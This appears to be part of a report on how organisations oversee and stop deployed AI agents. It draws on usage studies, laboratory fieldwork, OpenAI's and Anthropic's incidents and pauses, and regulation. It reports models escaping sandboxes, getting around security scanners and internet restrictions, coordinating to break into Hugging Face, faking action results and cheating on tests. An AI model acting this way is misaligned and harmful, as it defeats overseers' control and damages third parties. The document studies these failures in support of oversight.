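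## What records of deployed agents show

Records of deployed agents cover weeks or months of real use, much longer than the experiments on approval prompts did. They show how people supervise an agent when nobody tells them how, and how long developers take to notice when an agent does something serious.

### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of data from late 2025 and early 2026. The first comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. The researchers could not link these calls into sessions. Privacy rules also kept them from reading the data, so they had a Claude model assess features such as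 each action's risk.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users were also more likely to interrupt the agent during a turn, which runs from when it starts work until it stops. They interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

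Anthropic explains that people change how they supervise. New users decide on each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Fewer approvals therefore don't necessarily mean less oversight, and Anthropic advises regulators against requiring a person to approve every action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also lists approval fatigue as a drawback of asking for permission every time. An engineer who clicks through two hundred requests may oversee the maintenance agent less well than one who ignores most of them and watches the payment system.

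The figures don't show that this happens, though. The news site The Decoder read them as evidence that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". People interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context in 32% of cases, because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had already got enough help in 7%. Someone who stops an agent because it is slow is paying attention, but has not necessarily prevented any harm. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also bring harder tasks that need more input. Both figures are averages over users with similar experience, so the people who approve everything automatically may not be the ones who interrupt.

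The study also does not measure whether interruptions came in time. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, then fell somewhat. A user who approves everything automatically and first checks after 45 minutes can only review what the agent has already done.

People were less involved in more complex work. Some human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, compared with 67% for the most complex. The true shares are probably lower, because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions in the sample appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

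Agents also stopped on their own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. These pauses are useful, but a company can't count them as part of its own power to intervene, because a new version of the model might ask less often.

A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. As in the first study's Claude Code data, these were interactive sessions, where a person gives the agent instructions as it works. The software company's agent would also work on Sunday night, when nobody is giving it instructions.

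### Checking results that look right

Watching an agent helps only if the overseer can recognise a mistake. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) report fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists were testing whether agents could do ordinary analysis. Passi and Singh distinguish three kinds of oversight: auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it as it runs, and steering it through instructions and limits set beforehand.

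In the clearest example of auditing, the agent had a recording of fruit flies under a light that switched on and off. It had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error and the agent would have passed. The team found the mistake only by reconstructing what the agent had done.

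Reconstructing an agent's work can take more time than an overseer has. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 250 words a minute. If each of the maintenance agent's twenty tickets a day produced a log that long, an engineer would need almost ten hours to read a day's logs.

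Monitoring can be quicker if the overseer knows what to look for. A walking fly moves its left and right front legs in opposite phase, so the lead researcher could glance at a plot of the two legs and see whether the analysis still made sense. But he also described an error that such a plot may not show. Some programming languages number items from zero and others from one, and if an agent confuses them, it attaches every label to the wrong video frame, but the plot still looks plausible. Passi and Singh recommend showing overseers a few well-chosen signals instead of a complete log, but those signals won't show faults that don't affect them.

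The scientists steering the agent had to decide how much to tell it. If they gave it only sparse instructions, it had to choose its own method and could choose badly. Full instructions required the scientists to do much of the thinking themselves, and anyone else who wanted the same result would have to write equally detailed ones. The software company would face this choice whenever it gave its agent a new kind of work.

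These scientists ran set tasks and examined the results afterwards instead of watching the agents continuously, so their fieldwork is better evidence about auditing than about live supervision. They were also experts whose job was to look for mistakes. If an agent's shortcut could look like a success to them at first, a busy engineer would probably miss some shortcuts.

### A long-running model inside OpenAI

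OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model built to work by itself for very long periods, which is closer to an open-ended deployment. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it was told to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and published them on a public website. In another, a security scanner blocked it from retrieving other systems' private solutions, and it found a way around it.

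OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even if nobody would approve the outcome. Hossain and colleagues' reviewers faced this problem.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. OpenAI then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

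That judgement partly reflects luck. One missed action was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on a machine. The command did no damage because it timed out before it ran. OpenAI also gives no counts for the replay, and the model did not always attempt the same thing the second time.

OpenAI then restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. In this case, an overseer found its restrictions failing, stopped the agent and brought it back under closer supervision. But the reported period without a serious circumvention is short. If it lasted six weeks, the daily chance of a serious circumvention was constant, and OpenAI would have noticed any that occurred, it could be 95% confident only that this chance was below about 7%.

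The model had published results from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results, but other people had already seen them, and six later record-setting entries cite the withdrawn submission.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published this account on July 20, 2026, the same day its investigators found evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had left the new safeguards off to measure what the models could do (OpenAI, 2026).

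The news site CyberScoop noted that the trouble had started more than two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run left a message for other agents on an internal software service on May 12, although the agents were meant to work separately. By May 26, agents had reached the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team saw signs of both problems. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test, and those on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped.

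On July 4, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. Staff investigated and found that someone or something had gained administrator access, so they took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling this response did not know how significant the agents' messages to one another were. Testing resumed on July 7. A day later, agents were back on the internet and exchanging messages again.

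Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and obtained credentials and some private data. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible only after an alarm on July 19.

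The length of the delay therefore depends on the starting point. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began, 23 days after the first alarm and 69 days after the first message. Some people at OpenAI saw the early signs and others had the authority to stop the tests, but what the first group knew did not reach the second in a form that made them act. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signs could have led to a faster response.

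Better monitoring might have shortened the delay. OpenAI later ran the review system it uses in its products on some of the records, and reports that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew which records to check. The alarm on June 27 worked, but staff decided to let the agents continue.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the attack for METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply by the morning of July 12, before OpenAI had intervened. They attribute the drop to the attack's failure to achieve the agents' goals and to the end of many agents'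 runs, including those of every coordinator they had identified. An open-ended deployment would have no scheduled end, so an overseer could not rely on one to curb such an attack.

As in AISI's tests, those runs continued to have effects after they were stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how, on July 19, a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI also had trouble finding everything it needed to shut down. By July 23, staff had reported that all work involving the main model's family was shut down, but on July 29 they found another version still in use.

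### How long developers took to find out

Two other incidents in 2026 went on for longer before outsiders learned of them. In one, an AI agent gained access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and in the other, models that Anthropic was testing breached other organisations' systems.

| Incident | Began | Developer learned of it | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | July 11 | July 20 | July 21 |
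| Access to Australian Medicare | June 18 | August | September 10, to the Australian government |
| Anthropic's test breaches | April | by July 30 | July 30 |

The developer learned of the Medicare access between six and eleven weeks after it happened, and the government learned of it after twelve weeks. Anthropic's breaches were three to four months old when they were disclosed, though Anthropic may have known about them for part of that time. AISI noticed its own July incident after three days.

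An agent can do a lot during delays this long. At two hundred changes a day, the maintenance agent would make 1,800 changes in nine days and at least 8,800 in the time it took to discover the Medicare access. The break-in at Hugging Face was over in three days. A company that promised to regain control within two hours of losing it would break that promise if it took a week to learn of the loss.

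The attack on Hugging Face also shows how much detection can depend on outsiders. OpenAI's alarm on July 19 concerned its internal systems. OpenAI connected the two events after it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. A victim without a capable security team might not have been able to confirm the link.

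### Longer runs than experts expected

The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment backed by many governments, judged in February 2026 that long autonomous operation was not yet feasible. Anthropic's figures from the same month are consistent with this, as even its longest turns were mostly under an hour. By July, OpenAI was describing models that may act over "hours, days, or even weeks", and some agents in the Hugging Face incident had enough computing budget to run for many days.

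So the judgement was out of date on running time within about five months, though it may have held up better on reliability. OpenAI's long-running model disproved a mathematical conjecture, but OpenAI had to pause its use because it did not stay within its limits. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test. An agent can evidently run long enough to do serious damage before it can be trusted to do useful work for that long. Companies that waited for reliable long-running agents before preparing to oversee them would have prepared too late.

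The group also kept working after individual agents' runs ended. OpenAI found that agents could pick up where others had left off because their messages and files remained. A time limit on each agent therefore doesn't limit the length of a project if one agent can leave work for the next. The maintenance agent's notes could also let work continue across restarts, even if nobody intended that.

### Incidents nobody has found

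Incident records include only the incidents that someone noticed, so they undercount incidents and make detection look faster than it is. Suppose an agent causes one incident a month for a year, and half are found after two weeks and half after a year. At the end of that year, the company knows of six incidents, found after an average of two weeks, but the average for all twelve will be 27 weeks.

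Some cases are discovered only when a company has a reason to review its records. When OpenAI reviewed its records after the attack, it found that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services as part of the same incident, and a few more accounts in unrelated tests.

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had faked the recorded result of an action in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases they found were small and obvious experiments, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. These false records can mislead an overseer even though the agents were mostly trying to fool the program that scored the test. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

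Wijk and colleagues also had too much material to read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Its analysis alone ran to well over a thousand pages. The model had taken part in the attack, and they say they might not have noticed if it had misled them. An overseer with years of logs would face the same problem on a larger scale.

METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These cases show that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated event. They don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without such an incident or how many incidents METR never heard about.

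A failure rate can mislead even when the number of agents is roughly known. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that led to the attack, and about 700 took part, which is a few per cent at most. But the tests included many tasks that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Agents with easier work might have behaved very differently. The agents also did not decide independently, since more than 90% of those active on the message board joined the attack once it was under way. Counting 700 separate failures would therefore exaggerate how often an agent goes wrong by itself, though treating the attack as a single failure would hide how quickly a failure can spread between agents that share a system.

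Each of these records covers less than a year of an agent's operation. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts cover weeks or months, when most of the people who set up an agent are still around and remember how it works.

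## Whether organisations keep the power to stop an agent and use it

A company may not use an off switch that passes every test if stopping the agent would do too much harm to its business. In the first year of the deployment, the software company's engineers could take over the maintenance agent's work within an hour. By the fifth year, some of those engineers have left, and the rest have not released an update by hand in a long time. The sales team has promised customers a fix for any serious bug within a day. Other programs now depend on the agent too, such as a billing system that reads a file the agent writes every night.

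### The rising cost of a stop

Suppose an alarm indicates that an agent is about to cause €5 million of damage, which the company could prevent by stopping the agent for a day. In purely financial terms, stopping the agent is worthwhile if €5 million multiplied by the probability that the alarm is right is more than the stop would cost.

| | Cost of a one-day stop | Chance of damage above which a stop is worthwhile |
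|---|---|---|
| First year | €20,000 | 0.4% |
| Fifth year | €1 million | 20% |
| Fifth year, with engineers ready to take over | €50,000 | 1% |

If one alarm in twenty is right, then by this calculation the company should stop the agent in the first year but let it run in the fifth, even though the switch works as well as ever. Keeping engineers ready to take over would make a stop worthwhile again. Each stop would cost €50,000 and avoid an expected loss of €250,000, saving €200,000 per alarm. If this readiness cost €300,000 a year, it would pay for itself with two alarms a year but not with one. A company whose agent rarely raises an alarm would therefore be tempted not to keep engineers ready.

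The calculation understates the case for stopping if the alarm concerns the stop command, because the company could then lose its chance to respond to any later alarm. The manager who decides may also have a reason to wait, since they would have to explain the outage, while nobody would see the damage that stopping the agent prevented.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about whole societies. It holds that people could permanently lose influence over their economies, governments and cultures without any sudden takeover by an AI system. The argument runs roughly as follows:

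1. These institutions serve people partly because they need them. Employers need workers, for example, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
2. As AI systems become cheaper or better at this work, competition pushes each organisation to use them instead of people.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them, and people lose leverage such as the ability to strike.
4. Losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in another. Firms that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying against limits on it.
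5. Eventually people depend on the AI systems for so much, and have so little power left, that they cannot reverse the change.

In EleutherAI's model of monitoring and evasion, the danger comes from uncooperative AI labour, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument could hold even if every agent obeyed its owner. The software company might be willing to stop its agent for a month only if its competitors stopped theirs too.

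One objection to the third step is that people can keep power after others stop needing their work. Pensioners vote, own property and often gain a lot from government budgets. But they live in societies that still need other people, so their example does not show what would happen if institutions needed hardly anyone. Another objection is that obedient AI systems would warn their owners about the danger and help them coordinate. That might work, although an owner who was alone in acting on the warning would still lose business to those who ignored it. The argument also gives no rates, so readers cannot use it to estimate how long the process would take.

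For a single company, the first two steps matter most, since competition can make a stop unaffordable long before people lose any political power.

### OpenAI's pauses

Despite strong competition, some AI developers stopped part of their work in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused some training of its frontier models and moved resources to safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* pointed to the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI released Astra in early September.

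Later that month, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI said that its monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it within another three. But the automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand only about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI said the failure had led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

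OpenAI has since introduced a central stop system called Control Room. Every research job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before it generates output. Once someone stops a job, Control Room rejects its further requests, so the stop works even if the job does not respond to a command to halt. OpenAI says this takes at most 35 seconds. That time is measured from when Control Room receives the instruction, so the system does not shorten any delay while staff decide whether to give it.

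After the September incident, OpenAI also paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause was a real sacrifice, since OpenAI's researchers had said they would give up a large share of their computing power to keep frontier coding agents. But it applied only to internal work, while ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to developers kept running, so it is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI would withdraw an agent its customers depend on.

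OpenAI said it would not resume training until it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses in future, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*. It resumed on October 1, after an 11-day pause. During the pause, it used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said the exercise had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting them.

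This assurance is limited because it leaves open routes that are harder to exploit. OpenAI also set the condition for resuming, judged for itself that the condition was met, and told the public three weeks later. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

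OpenAI also postponed a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, to give itself more time to meet its safety criteria, and then released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). A company can evidently give up a planned release when a model does badly on safety tests. That is easier than withdrawing a model already in use, because no customer has built anything on an unreleased model.

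### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's record is also mixed. In February 2026, it revised its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause when safeguards were inadequate. Later that year, after its models breached other organisations' systems during tests, the company froze some of its training environments and paused non-essential training.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January, and that smaller research projects are continuing. The chief executive said no incident had caused the delay, so this is a rare example of a developer stopping before something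 went wrong.

Anthropic is also trying out a rule to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable, so that the new model doesn't immediately speed up work on its successor. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry, and attributes the gap to pressure from investors who want new models quickly.

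None of this amounts to a general willingness to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which announced the delay, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

Outsiders also have little way to check the delay. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. It still accepts that the delay is real, because the company's share prospectus also listed it, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. This suggests that companies could make such decisions more credible by stating them where a lie would have consequences.

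In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that the steps are far too small. He wants AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China.

An advance agreement that bound every competitor could make stopping less of a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on a limit to their models' capability and on what they must show before they exceed it, but the proposal has not become an agreement. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out a difficulty with one of his suggested measures, how well a model predicts text. Each company tests on different data, and later training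 can make a model more capable without changing its score.

### Duties that recur and duties met once

Laws could also require companies to keep the power to stop their agents. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system through a "stop" button and to override or reverse its output. The EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt note in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

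Even then, many agents will fall outside these obligations. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that maintains ordinary business software would probably not be high-risk.

More detailed guidance comes from Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which grew out of a meeting of experts from companies, governments and universities. Its companion report on agents sets out ten principles, but they are not law. Three of them concern lasting oversight:

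- *Interruptibility* means that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so.
- *Run-time assurance* means that the agent still has the properties that somebody checked before deployment, even as its memory and surroundings change.
- *Human oversight* means that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

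The table separates the duties that a company or its supplier can meet once from those that continue.

| Duty | Source | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Design a high-risk system so that people can stop and override it | EU AI Act, Article 14 | before the system goes on the market |
| Monitor a high-risk system in use | EU AI Act, Article 72 | throughout the deployment |
| Assess and reduce risks from the most powerful general-purpose models | EU code of practice, which is voluntary | continuously after release |
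| Build a shutdown mechanism outside the agent's reasoning | Singapore companion report | when the developer builds the agent |
| Decide how serious a problem must be to justify intervention | Singapore companion report | when the company deploys the agent |
| Watch for drift without relying on the agent's own reports | Singapore companion report | continuously |
| Obtain a human decision before certain actions | Singapore companion report | each time the agent reaches such an action |

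The continuing duties mostly concern monitoring the agent. A company could meet all of them and still be too dependent on the agent to stop it, because none of the duties in the table requires it to keep a way of working without the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues make a related criticism of the EU AI Act, which they say rests on an unstated assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment.

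The companion report also recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This would spare the software company's engineers many routine requests. But a clean record is weak evidence about rare failures, and each relaxation makes the company more dependent on the agent. The company should therefore decide in advance what would make it restore the requirements, such as a new model from the vendor.

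### Permissions that expire

A company can limit its dependence by giving each of the agent's permissions an end date. Suppose the engineers grant 13 new permissions every quarter. If permissions never expire, the agent has 260 of them after five years. If each lasts one quarter and the engineers renew half, the number levels off at 26. If they renew nine in ten, it levels off at 130. If they renew everything without review, the number grows as if permissions never expired.

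Expiry works because a forgotten permission ends without anyone having to act. The overseer in the six-state game was safer when the system refused unanswered requests, and an expiring permission applies the same rule to requests approved long ago. But a permission may expire during important work, so the engineers need a warning in time to review it.

The overseer's own credentials, by contrast, should not lapse, because an expired security certificate can disable the stop command. The company should renew these certificates well before they expire and test the stop command after each renewal.

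### Rehearsed shutdowns

The September incident at OpenAI is a good reason to rehearse a shutdown. A rehearsal might have revealed that the automatic stop did not work and that staff were unsure what to do if it failed. OpenAI's later exercise with teams of agents was a rehearsal of a kind, and it found weaknesses, but it was mainly meant to test whether agents could escape.

Sending an agent unannounced stop orders tests whether it obeys. A full rehearsal also tests the organisation. The software company would measure how long staff took to decide, how long the agent took to stop, and which other systems failed without it. It would also check for anything left running. Casper and Mindermann's companion report does not cover how to retire an agent, but its list of topics for future work would make a useful checklist:

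- revoke the agent's credentials
- end its background tasks and any agents it started
- release its cloud and network resources
- delete or export its data
- preserve the records that an investigator would need

A short rehearsal may not reveal the problems a longer stop would cause. A one-hour stop might end before the billing system needs its nightly file, and customers might notice nothing. In an 11-day stop like OpenAI's, the maintenance agent would miss 2,200 changes at its usual rate. The company could start with an hour and work up to several days.

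Rehearsals cost least early in the deployment, when the company seems least likely to need them. On the figures above, a one-day rehearsal costs €20,000 in the first year and €1 million in the fifth if the company has let its engineers lose their readiness. Early rehearsals would also reveal hidden dependencies, such as the billing file, while they are still easy to remove.

### A way to work without the agent

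While the agent is stopped, the company only needs people who can do the urgent part of its work. If the agent closes twenty tickets a day and each would take an engineer half an hour, replacing it completely would take ten hours of work a day. If only four of the tickets are urgent, one engineer could handle those in two hours and leave the rest until the agent is running again. But if the engineers are out of practice and take three times as long, the urgent tickets alone would take six hours.

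Regular practice should help prevent this. The engineers could close two tickets a day by hand, which would take about an hour, and sometimes release an update without the agent. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial offers some indirect support, but fixing software is a different job, and an hour a day may not be enough to keep up with a system the agent is constantly changing.

A second agent from another vendor would be a cheaper substitute and would help if the first vendor's service failed. It would help less if both agents shared a weakness, or if the company needed to stop using agents altogether.

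The company can also reduce the cost of a stop through its customer contracts. If these allowed a week for fixes during a safety shutdown, instead of a day, the engineers would have less to do by hand and the manager would have fewer penalties to weigh against the alarm.
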